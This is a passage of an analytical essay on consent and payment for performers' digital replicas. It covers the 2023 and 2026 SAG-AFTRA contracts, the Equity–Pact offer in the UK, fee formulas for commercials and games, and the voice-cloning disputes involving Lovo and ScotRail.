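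Changes for particular markets are exempt as well. The contract gives two examples: replacing dialogue about a plane crash in the version that airlines show, and altering dialogue to fit the "cultural norms" of a country. Few actors would mind the first, but the second could matter a great deal, for instance if a character's husband becomes his brother and the replica says so in the performer's own voice.

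The 2023 contract also lets producers adapt a performer's voice, lips and body to a foreign language. When members asked why dubbing did not require informed consent, SAG-AFTRA replied that existing contracts already permitted dubbing. In traditional dubbing, however, another actor speaks the translated lines. A performer who agreed to that has not obviously agreed to let producers generate Spanish lines, for example, in her own voice, and she may not know enough Spanish to check them.

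The rules on using a replica do not cover two customary uses: actions that would seriously endanger a person, and scenes in which nobody could recognize the performer, such as those with a masked character. The second exclusion is easy to justify because a performer's main complaint about an unwanted replica is that people will mistake it for her.

A different kind of exception protects free expression. Producers may use an independently created replica without consent where the First Amendment, the free speech clause of the US Constitution, would protect the use. The contract lists comment, criticism, scholarship, satire, parody, docudramas, and historical or biographical works. The exception does not cover employment-based replicas, so an actor who works on a satire keeps her say over her own replica, while an actor whom the satire mocks has none. Satire would be difficult if its targets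 could veto it. The case for docudramas and biographies is weaker, because many of them are ordinary commercial films that could pay for a cast. The exception's scope depends on how courts interpret the First Amendment, which neither the union nor the studios control.

### How specific a description has to be

If the description is vague, a bold heading and a separate signature show only that the performer agreed to something. The contract has no sample description and does not list what one must contain, such as the lines, the setting or whether the scene is violent. SAG-AFTRA answers "Not at all" to the question of whether the word "reasonably" gives producers "an out". The union says it is confident that legal precedent would lead an arbitrator to require a specific description, and it advises members to contact it if a description seems inadequate.

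The union cites no precedent or arbitration to support its prediction. If the prediction were right, the word "reasonably" would have no effect. Arbitrators might well assume that the two sides included the word for a purpose, most obviously to give producers some leeway.

The description "use of the performer's replica in the picture" must be too vague, because it adds nothing to the contract, which already limits this consent to the picture. "The replica will speak the attached ten lines to her sister in the hospital scene" is clearly specific enough. A description such as "use in scenes that the performer is unavailable to film" is harder to judge. It gives the producer's reason for wanting the replica but not what the replica will do, which is what the actor most needs to know on Manson's account of consent.

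Producers also have a fair point, since nobody knows at the start of a shoot which scenes will need repair, and if the description had to specify every word, each rewrite would require a new signature. A sensible standard might be that both sides could watch a finished scene and tell whether the description covers it. "Any of her character's lines in the attached script" would meet that standard, and it is broad consent in Manson's sense because it permits many things within a clear boundary. The standard would rule out "scenes that she is unavailable to film", which covers whatever the producer chooses to shoot while she is away.

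The producer normally drafts the description of how the replica will be used, and a broader description lets the producer avoid asking for consent again. A well-known actor has an agent who can push back, but an extra who reads the description on a voucher at the start of a shift is much less likely to object, even though the union's contract applies the same standard to both.

### The 2026 changes

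The 2026 contract runs from July 2026 to June 2030. Several of its new terms close gaps in the consent rules, according to the Association of Talent Agents, whose summary describes the deal before members ratified it.

One gap involved replicas that a producer builds from a picture's own footage, without a scan. Under the 2023 wording, a producer could have argued that neither set of replica rules covered these replicas, though the clause on altering recorded performances might have covered some cases. They now count as employment-based replicas, but without a session the producer has no 48-hour notice to give, so the performer may first hear of the replica when the producer asks to use it.

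"Scripted" now refers only to a script that the performer received by the last day she performed the scene. The exception therefore no longer covers turning the apology into a threat, because the new lines were written after that day. But suppose the script contained a line she found offensive, and she persuaded the director to drop it during filming. The line would still count as "scripted", so a producer could try to restore it with the replica and claim the exception. An arbitrator might reject that claim, but the clause would be better if it were based on what the performer agreed to say.

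The new contract reverses the dubbing rule by requiring producers to get consent before using a replica to dub a performance into another language. This applies only to productions that begin principal photography on or after July 1, 2027. Earlier productions apparently stay under the old rule, no matter when they are dubbed.

The contract's security requirements are also new. In 2023 the union conceded that the contract had no language on storing replicas, and referred members to state privacy laws. Producers must now limit access to people with a "legitimate business need" and make "commercially reasonable efforts" to prevent unauthorized use or copying. The protection against leaks and theft depends on what counts as commercially reasonable, and a small film will probably be held to a lower standard than a large studio. Producers also may not use fingerprints, palmprints or iris scans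 for purposes unrelated to the picture.

Another new rule, in the contract's casting section, allows producers to use recordings of interviews and auditions only for casting. Actors often audition by sending in a video made at home, and a few seconds of speech are enough to clone a voice. The rule seems to prevent producers from making replicas from the tapes of actors they did not hire.

Under the 2026 rule, producers may not use a replica during a strike if the use requires the performer's consent and she could refuse to work. According to SAG-AFTRA, consent given before a strike remained valid under the 2023 contract for the specific use it covered. The 2026 rule appears to suspend even that consent, which would otherwise let producers use a striking actor's replica.

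Producers must now have an "articulable business reason" when they ask to scan someone, but they do not have to volunteer it when hiring. The requirement may discourage producers from scanning whole casts out of habit, but it does less to help performers decide whether to consent, because they may not be told the reason. An actor could reasonably treat "we need you in the background of a battle" differently from "we may want to shoot without you". She can ask for the reason, but it is not clear that the producer has to answer.

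Unlike the other rules, the rule on minors cannot be waived by anyone. Producers may not use a child's replica to depict the child nude or in simulated sexual activity. In Calabresi and Melamed's terms, this is an inalienable right. Because neither the parents nor the child can consent to this most serious use, the rule also avoids some of the uncertainty about when a parent's power to consent should pass to the child.

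### The British offer

British performers had no comparable terms when the US contract took effect. The Canary (2026) reported in June that the agreement between Equity and Pact, the trade body of the UK's film and television producers, contained no AI protections. British actors also have less legal protection outside their contracts, since UK law gives people no general right to their own image.

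Equity's members had put pressure on the producers by threatening to withhold consent together. An actor who refuses a scan alone may lose the part to someone else, but if nearly everyone refuses, producers have few others to scan. In December 2025 the union held an indicative ballot, which tests opinion without authorizing industrial action, asking members whether they would refuse to be scanned on set. According to IBC, the 7,732 people eligible were actors, stunt performers and dancers who had worked under the agreement since 2021, and the union had never before balloted all of them. Turnout was 75.1%, and 99.6% of those who voted said they would refuse.

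Pact improved its offer, and in January BroadwayWorld's *Performers Offered Better AI Protections After Ballot* (2026) reported that Equity saw progress but was prepared to hold a statutory ballot on industrial action if the final terms were not good enough. Equity sent a delegation to the US negotiations in April. Wiggin's *AI and the creative industries* (2026) reports that after SAG-AFTRA's members ratified their deal, Equity said it would "accept no less than the global industry standard".

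In November, Equity and Pact announced a three-year offer. Cedar News' *Actors in UK to get more rights over their ‘digital replicas’* (2026) explains that producers would get permission to use a replica in a specific project instead of "blanket consent", and could not use replicas during a strike where the performer's consent is necessary. EconoTimes' *UK Equity Members Covered by Pact Film and TV Deals to Vote* (2026) adds that performers would be paid for the use of their replicas, and that producers would have to limit access to people with a legitimate business need. The strike and access terms closely match those in the US contract. EconoTimes takes the detailed terms from a Guardian report, and Equity's public summary confirms only that the offer protects digital likenesses.

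Equity's general secretary, Paul W Fleming, calls these "the best AI provisions in the business" (quoted in Creamer, 2026, *Equity secures AI protections for performers*). That is hard to confirm from the reported terms. Permission for each project is the central protection in both countries, but the reports mention no notice period before a scan and no standard for describing a use. Without such a standard, a performer who agrees to one project could be agreeing to any use within it. The full agreement may well include such a standard. In June, Equity members approved a separate deal for productions commissioned by the Welsh-language broadcaster S4C. That deal does require "prior informed consent" for digital recreation, in EconoTimes' words.

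Neither country's performers won a right to refuse the use of their work to train AI systems. Equity asked for informed consent to training, but it told members that the offer contains no explicit protection, according to EconoTimes. In the US, a producer paid to license performances to an outside company for training a public AI system must notify the union and discuss the deal if asked, but performers cannot veto it. SAG-AFTRA said in 2023 that it could not win a ban while courts were still deciding whether training requires permission.

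Equity recommended the offer to the almost 8,000 members who could vote on it. The replica terms came in the same package as increases in minimum rates of 24% for the biggest films and 9% for television, so members could not vote on them separately. Voting closed at noon on November 30, 2026. If members accepted, the agreement will run from January 2027 to the end of 2029.

### The clauses and the conditions of valid consent

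The US clauses strengthen information and scope more than the other conditions of valid consent. Before 2023, a performer might learn of a scan from the crew member who led her to it. She now learns of it in advance, knows which production it is for, and has a description she can show to an agent or the union.

The description cannot include everything an actor would want to know. "The replica will speak ten lines to her sister" does not specify whether it speaks them tenderly or with contempt, and actors are hired largely for such choices. The contract does not give the actor the preview and veto that Danaher and Nyholm recommend. Film actors rarely control the final cut either, but they give the performance that the editor cuts. An actor who signs for a replica may have no say in how it delivers the lines, and she will not know how it turned out until the film is finished.

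The clauses are strongest on scope. They come close to the arrangement Pistilli and Trevelin favour, in which performers share a set of protections that each can choose to relax. By default, a producer may not use the replica for new performances or in other productions, and each description the actor signs allows a limited exception. For example, an actor who permits a replica to speak ten lines in a drama does not have to foresee and exclude its use in a political advertisement.

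The clauses do much less to make consent voluntary, because a producer can still refuse to hire a performer who declines the scan, as SAG-AFTRA confirms. Notice does give the performer time to think, and the separate signature makes it harder to agree by accident.

Where an exception applies, the performer does not consent at all, because the union has agreed on her behalf that producers may adjust dialogue or alter a film for a foreign market. Such agreements are a normal part of collective bargaining, but they are a weak substitute for personal consent. SAG-AFTRA's *TV/Theatrical Contracts 2023 Referendum Booklet* (2023) gave members a summary of the terms when voting opened and said the full text would follow in the coming weeks. *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (Dalton, 2026) reports that about 19% of eligible members voted in 2026. Since 91.4% of them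 voted yes, only about 17% of eligible members approved the deal. Low turnout matters little for the clauses that require a signature, because each performer can still refuse to sign. It matters more for the exceptions, where the vote was the only consent anyone gave, and an actor who joins the union in 2028 will not have had a vote.

The 2023 contract requires an actor's consent to a replica but gives her limited means to enforce it. Claims over replicas go to arbitration, where the arbitrator can award only money and cannot order the producer to remove a scene. The actor has a veto until the producer uses the replica, as under Calabresi and Melamed's property rule, but if the producer ignores it, her position is closer to a liability rule. If the damages are roughly what she would have earned for the same work, a producer who expects her to refuse loses little by not asking. Larger awards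 would give producers more reason to ask, but the contract sets no figure.

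## How replicas are priced and paid for

Most union prices for replicas start from what the performer would have earned by doing the work in person. This method is easy to apply when a replica stands in for a day of filming, but much harder when it holds unscripted conversations with thousands of video game players at once, because there is no equivalent in-person job on which to base the price.

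### The scan and the days it replaces

SAG-AFTRA's 2023 film and television contract treats time in the scanner as ordinary work. If the producer scans a performer on a day she is already working, the time counts towards her hours. If she comes in on another day, the producer generally owes her a full day's pay at her own rate, but only half a day's pay if the producer scheduled the session for her convenience and it lasts no more than four hours. An extra who comes in just to be scanned also earns a day's pay. These payments cover the performer's time and don't depend on how the replica is later used.

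Payment for using the replica is separate. When the replica appears in scenes that the performer would otherwise have performed in person, the producer pays her daily rate or the union minimum, whichever is higher, for each day the scenes would have taken her. The producer estimates the number of days in good faith, using "objective criteria" that the contract does not list. The estimate leaves out overtime and the idle days between calls, which producers often have to pay for with a live actor.

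A performer receives residuals for a replica's performance if it stays in the picture and would have earned them had she given it in person. Formulas that depend on time or salary combine her own days with the replica's, up to the usual caps.

The producer owes nothing for the replica's work in three situations. The first is when the performer's salary would have covered the work anyway. For example, a "major role" performer in a one-hour television episode receives a fee that covers eight days. If she works for three days and her replica does the equivalent of three more, the fee covers all six. The second is when the replica appears in a scene that the performer also performed in person. The third is when she works under Schedule F, the part of the contract for performers with high flat salaries. SAG-AFTRA's summary of the 2023 terms puts the threshold at $80,000 for a film and $45,000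 for a television programme of an hour or more.

### Three days' work at the current rate

The Association of Talent Agents lists no change to these formulas in 2026, so this example assumes they still apply. The AMPTP's *2026-30 SAG-AFTRA Agreement Wage Tables* (2026) list a minimum of $1,283 for a day performer from July 2026 to June 2027. Suppose a replica does work that would have taken the performer three days.

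| Performer | Pay for three more days in person | Pay for the replica |
|---|---|---|
| Day performer on the minimum rate | 3 × $1,283 = $3,849 | $3,849 |
| The same performer, if she also filmed the scenes in person | $3,849 | $0 |
| Schedule F performer | $0 beyond her flat salary | $0 |

A producer who hires a day performer for one day and uses her replica for three owes her four days' pay, or $5,132 at minimum rates. She earns as much from the replica as she would have earned on set, and has three days free for other work. The replica can be the more expensive choice for the producer, because the minimum for a week of her own work is $4,456.

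Paying a Schedule F performer nothing extra for the use of her replica is easy to defend, though it looks harsh. Her salary covers her work on the whole picture, however many days it takes, so using the replica doesn't reduce what the producer pays her. The $80,000 Schedule F threshold for a film also equals about 62 days' pay at the minimum rate.

The zero in the middle row is harder to justify, because the exception doesn't limit how much the replica does in the scene. In the contract's example, the crew filmed an actor in the front seat of a car, and the producer moves the actor's replica to the back seat. Few people would expect three days' pay for that. But suppose the director decides after filming that an actor's scenes need restaging, which would have meant three days of reshoots. The producer would owe her $3,849 for calling her back, but apparently nothing for using the replica.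 She could withhold her consent if the new scenes depart from the script, and an arbitrator might confine the exception to small adjustments. As the exception is worded, though, this is the only one of the three cases in which the producer saves her wages.

If a producer uses an extra's replica in a speaking or other principal part, the extra earns the principal's minimum of $1,283 for each estimated day instead of the extra's $231. The contract sets no fee for using the replica as an extra in the same picture, and relies instead on the rule that producers may not use replicas to avoid hiring the people they depict.

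### Replicas in other productions

The minimum price for using the replica in another picture is the day rate ($231 for an extra). The contract doesn't mention an estimate of the days of work the replica replaces. If the minimum is a single day's pay, it is the same whether the replica walks through a door or plays the lead.

Schedule F performers have no guaranteed minimum payment for a replica, even though their flat salary paid for a different picture. A star can refuse until the offer is good enough. An actor whose salary only just passed the Schedule F threshold can also refuse, but has less reason to expect a second offer.

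The 2023 contract set no minimum price for independently created replicas, though producers had to pay pension and health contributions on whatever fee they agreed. According to the Association of Talent Agents, the 2026 contract sets the day performer rate as the minimum and adds residuals where a live performance would have earned them. The new minimum protects performers against a token payment, but it may be too low for a large part. Val Kilmer's replica is on screen for about 77 minutes, and the $1,283 minimum would be very little for a performance of that length. Estates and well-known actors will ask for far more, so the minimum matters mainly to performers who can't negotiate a higher fee.

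### Commercials

Advertisers pay performers a session fee for making a commercial and then use fees, which depend on where it runs and for how long. They also pay holding fees to keep the commercial available between runs. Under the contract that SAG-AFTRA (2025) negotiated with the advertising industry, a replica's performance costs 1.5 session fees for each commercial, as well as the use and holding fees that the performer would have earned in person. The advertiser may count one of the session fees towards the use fees. If s is the session fee and U is the total of use and holding fees, and the use fees come to at least s, the advertiser pays

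1.5s + U − s = U + 0.5s

Suppose the session fee is $800 and the commercial runs only on streaming platforms, where a year's use costs $10,000. Excluding holding fees, the performer receives $10,400. Almost all of this depends on how the advertiser uses the commercial rather than how long it took to make.

The contract gives the example of an actor who appears in a yogurt commercial. In a second commercial, her replica floats through her house to show how light the yogurt is. She earns one session fee for the original commercial, another if the advertiser scans her on a separate day, and 1.5 session fees for the floating scene. If the advertiser also makes a replica of a child who was an extra in the first commercial, and that replica floats while holding the yogurt, the child earns a principal performer's fees. An actor whose own contract guarantees her well above the minimum may earn nothing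 more, provided she negotiated the guarantee to include this work.

An advertiser may run a commercial for at most 24 months before it has to negotiate with the performer again. If the performer's character has become famous by then, the performer can ask for more money.

### Video games

The games contract of 2025 measures a voice replica's work by the amount of dialogue it produces. A performer earns one session fee for every 300 lines, at an average of about ten words a line, according to Slator's *Voice Actors to Vote on New Video Game Agreement Regarding AI Speech Technology* (2025). A single grunt or monster noise also counts as a line. In a chart of bargaining positions, SAG-AFTRA (2025) describes the two sides as agreed that part of a block would count as a whole one. On that basis, a replica that generates L lines earns

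pay = session fee × (L ÷ 300, rounded up)

A part of 12,000 words is about 1,200 lines and earns the performer four session fees. One more line would earn her a fifth fee. She isn't present when the replica produces the lines, so she has no count of her own to check against the company's. The company must therefore send a report within 90 days of the game's release showing which characters used a replica and how it calculated the pay, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*.

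A replica that talks live with players is priced differently because nobody can count its lines in advance. GamesBeat's *SAG-AFTRA board approves agreement with game companies on AI and new contract* gives the minimum as 7.5 times scale. If scale here means the same session fee, that is the price of 2,250 lines at the ordinary rate. SAG-AFTRA pointed out during the negotiations that such a character could speak "100 lines or a million lines", which at the ordinary rate would earn one session fee or 3,334 session fees. The live rate is therefore generous for a shopkeeper few players talk to, but very low for a companion who chats with them for years.

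A performer's earnings also depend on whether the company pays once or every year. In March 2025 the employers were offering a single payment of at least five times scale, which would also have covered unlimited dialogue of other kinds. The union called this "a full buyout" and asked for five times scale for each year of live use. GamesBeat reports the final multiple but not the period it covers. If a game stayed online for ten years, the performer would earn 7.5 session fees if paid once and 75 if paid yearly.

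Companies also owe a "secondary performance payment" when they reuse a visual performance in another game. SAG-AFTRA's *IMA Comparison Chart* (2025) shows that the union proposed a one-time payment of 125% of scale for this reuse. Independently created replicas have no minimum price in games unless they talk live with players.

### Making replicas cost as much as actors

The day-for-day formula in film and the fees in commercials both aim to make a replica cost as much as the actor, so that a producer cannot save on wages by replacing her. This aim is most explicit in the commercials contract, which bars advertisers from using synthetic performers "primarily or materially for reasons of economy". An advertiser who breaks this rule must pay the union's health and retirement plans the amount a human would have earned.

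Pay parity for replicas would achieve little if producers could switch to synthetic characters that resemble nobody and cost nothing. Proposals for a levy on synthetic performers rest on the same reasoning. The 2026 film and television contract instead allows a synthetic performer in a human role only if the character brings "significant additional value". TheWrap reports that producers must show this value in comparison with both a union performer in person and a replica of that performer.

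Under cost parity, nobody has to work out what a performer's likeness is worth, because the union and the studios have already agreed on wages. Parity also gives some protection to performers who never license their likeness, since a producer who must pay full wages for a replica has less reason to prefer it to a live cast.

But wages are only part of what a day of filming costs. A producer who replaces three days on set may also save on the crew, studio, travel and catering. Under parity, the producer keeps these savings, even though they depend on the performer's consent. Under the games contract, producers may save on wages too. *SAG-AFTRA's New Video Game Agreement* (Davis+Gilbert, 2025) predicts that more producers will turn to AI tools for their "potential cost savings", partly because producers can freely negotiate the price of independently created replicas.

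The day-for-day formula also works poorly when a replica does something the performer could not have done, which is often when replicas are most valuable. Suppose a film needs a flashback to a 60-year-old actor's character at 25. The formula applies to scenes that the performer "would otherwise have performed in person", and the producer could argue that this is not one of them, because without a replica a younger actor would have been cast. The older actor can still refuse or name a price, but he may be owed nothing under the formula.

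Even when the formula works as intended, it pays for the labour the replica replaces, not for what the replica contributes. The performer earns $3,849 for three days whether the film loses money or makes a fortune. She also earns residuals if the film succeeds later, but she would have earned those by performing in person too.

Producers can reply that wages have never tracked a film's profits, that they paid for the technology, and that the carpenter who builds the set gets no share either. The comparison with the carpenter is fair for a single picture, but it fails if the producer can keep using the replica, because a carpenter leaves no copy of himself to build the next set. In film and television, the producer has to return to the performer for the next picture, so she gets another chance to ask for a share. The lack of a share in the profits matters more when one payment buys use without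 a clear end.

### Buyouts and royalties

A buyout is a single payment that covers all later use, while a royalty grows with use or with the income from it. Both are possible in an online voice marketplace, where customers choose a cloned voice from a catalogue and pay to generate speech with it.

Some invented figures show what is at stake. Suppose that nine out of ten voices in a marketplace will earn $500 in royalties over their lifetime, that the tenth will earn $50,000, and that nobody can tell in advance which voice it will be. The average is

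0.9 × $500 + 0.1 × $50,000 = $5,450

The company offers each performer a choice between royalties and a buyout of $3,000. Nine out of ten performers would be better off with the buyout, and a performer with rent to pay might sensibly take it. But if 1,000 performers accept, the company pays $3 million instead of about $5.45 million in royalties.

Some discount is reasonable, since the performer gets certainty and the company takes on the risk that the voice will fail. But that risk is much smaller for the company than for any one performer, because successes and failures roughly even out across 1,000 voices. A 45% discount is high for so little risk. The company is also likely to know more than the performer about which voices sell.

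A SAG-AFTRA contract (2024) for translating games into other languages includes a buyout of a performer's recordings but excludes new material that a replica creates. For an extra 50% of a session fee, the company may reuse the recordings in later games and add-ons, but only as the performer made them. This limit weakens the obvious defence of buyouts, which is that performers and unions have always accepted them for recorded work.

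When a company buys out a recording, both it and the performer know exactly what is being sold. The company may reuse the lines in five more games, but they will be the same lines. With a replica, the company buys the ability to produce lines that nobody has written yet, for products that may not exist yet. Neither side has a sound basis for setting a price, and if the replica turns out to be worth far more than they guessed, the company keeps all of the extra value.

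Royalties avoid this guess, but the performer may wait years and receive almost nothing. She also depends on the company's count, and some uses are hard to count or bring in no money directly, such as a voice that reads announcements to a firm's own staff. Royalties also give her a financial reason to allow uses she would rather refuse.

When future use is unknown, whether a lump sum proves fair is largely luck, but the two sides can still agree on a fair formula. A reasonable formula would guarantee a minimum, increase the payment with use, and expire so that the performer can renegotiate once both sides know what the replica is worth. The commercials contract comes close to this with its session fees, use fees and 24-month limit. A single payment for live use in games would be much further from this formula, which is presumably why the union also proposed that performers' consent to such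 use lapse after five years.

### Objections that payment does not meet

Payment directly answers one of the seven objections to replicas, that performers get no fair share, but only to the extent that the payment formula fits the use. Cost parity also partly answers the objection that replicas take work from other people, because it removes one reason to use replicas. But the fee goes to the performer depicted, so a make-up artist who loses three days' work because of the replica receives none of the $3,849.

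Under these formulas, pay depends very little on what the replica says or does. In a game, the actor earns the same for ten words of abuse as for ten words of greeting. In a film, three days' work costs $3,849 whether the replica plays the scenes as the actor would have or in a way that embarrasses her. A higher rate would not give her more control or help viewers who believe she gave the performance herself.

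An extra who agrees to a scan because she fears losing future jobs is better off with a day's pay than without it, but the pay doesn't make her less afraid. Setting a price per 300 lines is also unlikely to reassure anyone who thinks a person's voice should not be for sale.

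## Voice actors' contracts and cloned voices

A price per 300 lines is useful only if someone counts the lines and the actor knows that her replica exists. Many voice actors can't rely on either, because they find work through casting sites and social media, record at home, and send the files to clients they may never meet. Those files contain everything a cloning system needs, so a client can clone a voice without the actor noticing. A screen actor usually notices when a producer wants to scan her, because she has to stand in front of the cameras.

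A audiobook narrator's recordings are easy to find. A narrator with ten audiobooks has probably published more than 50 hours of clean speech, far more than a clone requires. Book narrators and others are suing Google and Meta, alleging that the companies used their voices to develop AI. Both companies have asked federal judges to dismiss the suits, according to MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026).

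Many voice actors signed their contracts before cloning was practical. Media companies have long asked for rights in all technologies "now known or unknown", which let them move a recording from cassette to CD and then to download without asking again. Read literally, those words might also permit a clone, and a company can argue that they were meant to cover technologies nobody foresaw. But each new format carried the performance the actor had already given, and an actor who signed in 2005 had little reason to think she was permitting new performances. On Manson's account, what a person permits depends partly on shared practice at the time of signing. The company's argument is stronger for contracts signed after cloning became well known.

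### What 20 voice actors reported

For *PRAC3 (Privacy, Reputation, Accountability, Consent, Credit, Compensation)*, Sharma, Zhou and Berisha (2025) interviewed 20 professional voice actors in the United States with 4 to 20 years' experience. In interviews of about an hour each, they asked how the actors found work, what their contracts said and what they knew about AI, then grouped the answers by theme. Very few participants had a lawyer or union protection.

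One participant described an audiobook contract that allowed the publisher to replicate the narrator's voice. The permission was in an attachment, Exhibit A, which the publisher signed and the narrator never saw. If this is accurate, she did not consent to a replica, because only she could waive her claim and she could not do so through a page she didn't know about.

Another participant had recorded the original male voice of a large technology company's voice assistant. He received a session fee and a yearly payment not to work for competitors. His contract covered use "in any form or technology now known or unknown, in perpetuity". He later learned from his daughter and a friend that the company was renting his voice to other firms. It was used in commercials, explainer videos and a video game chatbot, and he received nothing extra. He told the interviewers that he had since renegotiated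 his pay, but the study's list of incidents records the attempt as failed.

His case is harder than the narrator's because he had the wording in front of him when he signed, and he regrets not showing it to a lawyer. But the contract apparently didn't specify who would use his voice or for what. Under Danaher and Nyholm's conditions for consent, he would need to know both, and his consent would have to cover each new customer.

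Written limits can fail too. One actor had a "No-AI" clause in a game contract, but the developers never saw it and synthesized the actor's voice. Two others said clients had treated email exchanges as granting permanent rights. Five reported hearing their audition recordings in finished work they hadn't been hired for. One participant said actors can't check whether a client is keeping to the agreement unless they happen to come across the result.

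These interviews with 20 people can show how consent fails, but not how often. Actors with bad experiences may have been more likely to take part, and the companies did not give their side. The list of incidents has 16 entries but seems to cover only about ten distinct cases, because Exhibit A accounts for three entries and several other stories appear twice. One of these cases is a fear about scams rather than an actual event. The evidence for hidden cloning clauses comes from one participant, as does the evidence for onward licensing.

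*V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)* (Sharma, Krishnagiri and colleagues, 2026) comes from a larger project with two of the same researchers. It classifies the risks of synthetic voices using 569 incidents from public databases, 2,221 Reddit posts and comments, and 1,067 reports from 187 people, 96 of them voice actors. One game actor reported that a company had cloned her voice to make "pick-ups", small corrections that studios normally call the actor back to record. She lost the extra session and is taking legal action. Other voice actors said they refuse long auditions when the job is vague, because they suspect the client is collecting material for a clone.

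The researchers invited reports of suspected incidents as well as experienced ones, and each participant supplied nearly six on average, so the 1,067 reports should not be counted as 1,067 confirmed cases. Sharma and colleagues say their classification does not measure how common or serious the harms are. The classification does make it less likely that the problems the 20 interviewees described were unique to them.

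The PRAC3 study proposes adding privacy, reputation and accountability to the usual demands for consent, credit and compensation. One participant heard what sounded like her own voice in a political commercial about gender issues, speaking words she had never recorded. Her complaint is about reputation, which the usual three demands leave out.

### What Lovo told two actors

Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, two voice actors in New York, asked their clients the questions that a careful performer should ask, so their lawsuit against the voice-generation company Lovo is a good test of how much such care achieves. *Opinion and Order* (Oetken, 2025) sets out the actors' account, which a judge must presume true when deciding whether to dismiss a case.

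In May 2020 an anonymous user of Fiverr, a marketplace for freelance work, hired Lehrman to record scripts for "research purposes only". When Lehrman asked, the client guaranteed that it would use the recordings for nothing else and confirmed that it would not rearrange the script. Rearrangement was a sensible worry, since an editor with enough recorded words can splice together new sentences. None of his reported questions was about cloning, which he apparently had no reason to expect. Lovo's lawyer later identified the client as a Lovo employee.

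Sage had received a similar message in October 2019 from an account the actors say belonged to one of Lovo's founders. The client told her the recordings were test scripts for radio advertisements, would stay inside the company and so would "not require rights of any sort". Lovo paid Sage $400 and Lehrman $1,200.

The actors discovered the clones when they heard what sounded like Lehrman narrating a podcast. Lovo was selling his voice to subscribers as "Kyle Snow" and Sage's as "Sally Coleman". The actors say Kyle Snow was the software's default voice, which customers may have used in thousands of projects. Lovo had also played Sage's real voice next to the clone in a pitch to investors.

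On this account, the actors' consent to internal research and testing did not cover selling clones of their voices to the public. Their fees make no difference, because $1,200 for research recordings is not payment for a product. It is also doubtful that their consent to the recording sessions was valid, since the client misdescribed the purpose.

Lovo replied to the actors' lawyers that its use was "fully permissioned" and that sales of the two voices were negligible. In court it relied on Fiverr's standard terms of service, which Oetken notes are the only plausible source of Lovo's right to use the recordings as it did. But the chats are much better evidence of what Lehrman and Sage meant to permit, because the two actors were discussing these particular jobs and asked about the limits before delivering anything.

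Oetken's ruling of July 2025 let several claims go ahead:

- The actors can argue that Lovo broke its contracts with them. Lovo objected that its staff had used screen names and that the chats left out important terms, but Oetken held that a screen name can serve as a signature. He left it open whether the messages contain everything that a contract needs.
- They can sue under New York's ban on commercial use of a person's voice without written consent. Lovo argued that a recent amendment about replicas of the dead showed that the law did not protect the living from them. Loeb & Loeb's *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc* (2025) explains that the court disagreed because the law already covered living people.
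- They can sue under consumer protection law, because Lovo promised its subscribers "full commercial rights" that it could not give without the actors' consent.
- Sage can claim copyright infringement for the use of her original recording, though not for the clone.

A one-year time limit did not end the New York claims. According to Skadden's *New York Court Tackles the Legality of AI Voice Cloning* (2025), the court reasoned that Lovo's software arguably copied the voices again each time it generated a new clip.

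Oetken dismissed the trademark claims and most of the copyright claims, because copyright protects particular recordings, not the voice itself. He let the actors rewrite their claim that training an AI system on the recordings infringed copyright.

Oetken also dismissed the fraud claim. New York limits fraud damages to what victims actually lost and excludes what they might have gained without the fraud. Lehrman and Sage had received the agreed fees and had not shown that the recordings were worth more. Oetken added that secretly intending to break a contract is not a separate fraud under New York law. Ethically, though, a company that never means to keep its promise acts worse than one that keeps it for two years and then breaks it, because it deceives the actor from the start.

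The actors may never get a verdict. Lovo asked the court to dismiss their revised claim about training, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a site that follows AI lawsuits. Before the hearing on that request, Lovo filed for liquidation on May 27, 2026, according to its *Notice of Bankruptcy* (2026). Oetken paused the case the next day. Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that the company estimated its assets at $245,224. Lehrman and Sage want to represent every actor whose voice Lovo used without permission. If 1,000 actors won and divided all of the company's assets, each would receive about $245, less than Lovo originally paid Sage.

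### The voice on the train

Lovo made specific promises, so it is fairly clear what the actors did not permit. The dispute over Scottish train announcements is less clear, because the company involved had a contract that it says covered synthetic voices.

In 2025 the train operator ScotRail introduced an AI announcer called Iona. BBC News' *'Stop using my voice'* reports that Gayanne Potter, a Scottish voiceover artist, recognized the voice as her own and asked ScotRail to remove it. She had recorded for the Swedish speech company ReadSpeaker in 2021 and understood that she was reading scripts for visually impaired people. She says she did not know that the contract allowed the company to sell her voice as part of an AI product.

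Classic FM's *Voiceover artist Gayanne Potter urging ScotRail to remove her voice* reports that Sky News had seen messages in which ReadSpeaker appeared to assure Potter's agents that it "would never sell them (the recordings) to anybody else". But ReadSpeaker pointed to a "very clear contract" that let it use synthesized voices for businesses and organizations.

Both statements could be literally true, because a company can keep an actor's recordings to itself and still sell a synthetic voice made from them. But Potter's agents presumably wanted to know whether strangers would use her voice, and an assurance about the recordings doesn't cover that. Actors in the PRAC3 interviews had a similar problem. One said they had signed away "the right to the performance and not the voice print", but if a contract doesn't mention the difference, each side can assume what it likes.

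ReadSpeaker's best argument is that a professional who signs a contract with a speech technology company should expect it to synthesize speech. That seems right, but an actor can know that a company will make a synthetic voice for a reading aid without knowing that a railway will use it. Whether Potter consented depends on how plainly the contract mentioned other customers and whether the messages to her agents gave her reason to discount those terms.

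ScotRail decided to replace Iona after Potter's criticism, according to BBC News' *ScotRail to replace controversial AI voice on trains*. Claridge reported in *ScotRail launches new AI announcer* (December 2025) that the new AI voice belongs to Vannessa Sloan, a ScotRail employee. ScotRail again worked with ReadSpeaker, and one of its directors told Rail Technology Magazine that the new system was "ethically produced".

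The two announcers' cases are close to a controlled comparison because the railway, supplier and use were the same. Passengers already knew Sloan's voice from station announcements, so she could judge what it would be like to hear herself on a train. Potter learned about Iona only after it was in use. The replacement arrangement is therefore much better on information and scope. But it offers nothing to the human announcers who might otherwise have recorded the messages, and it leaves open whether ReadSpeaker may sell Potter's voice to someone else.

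### Signing for a child

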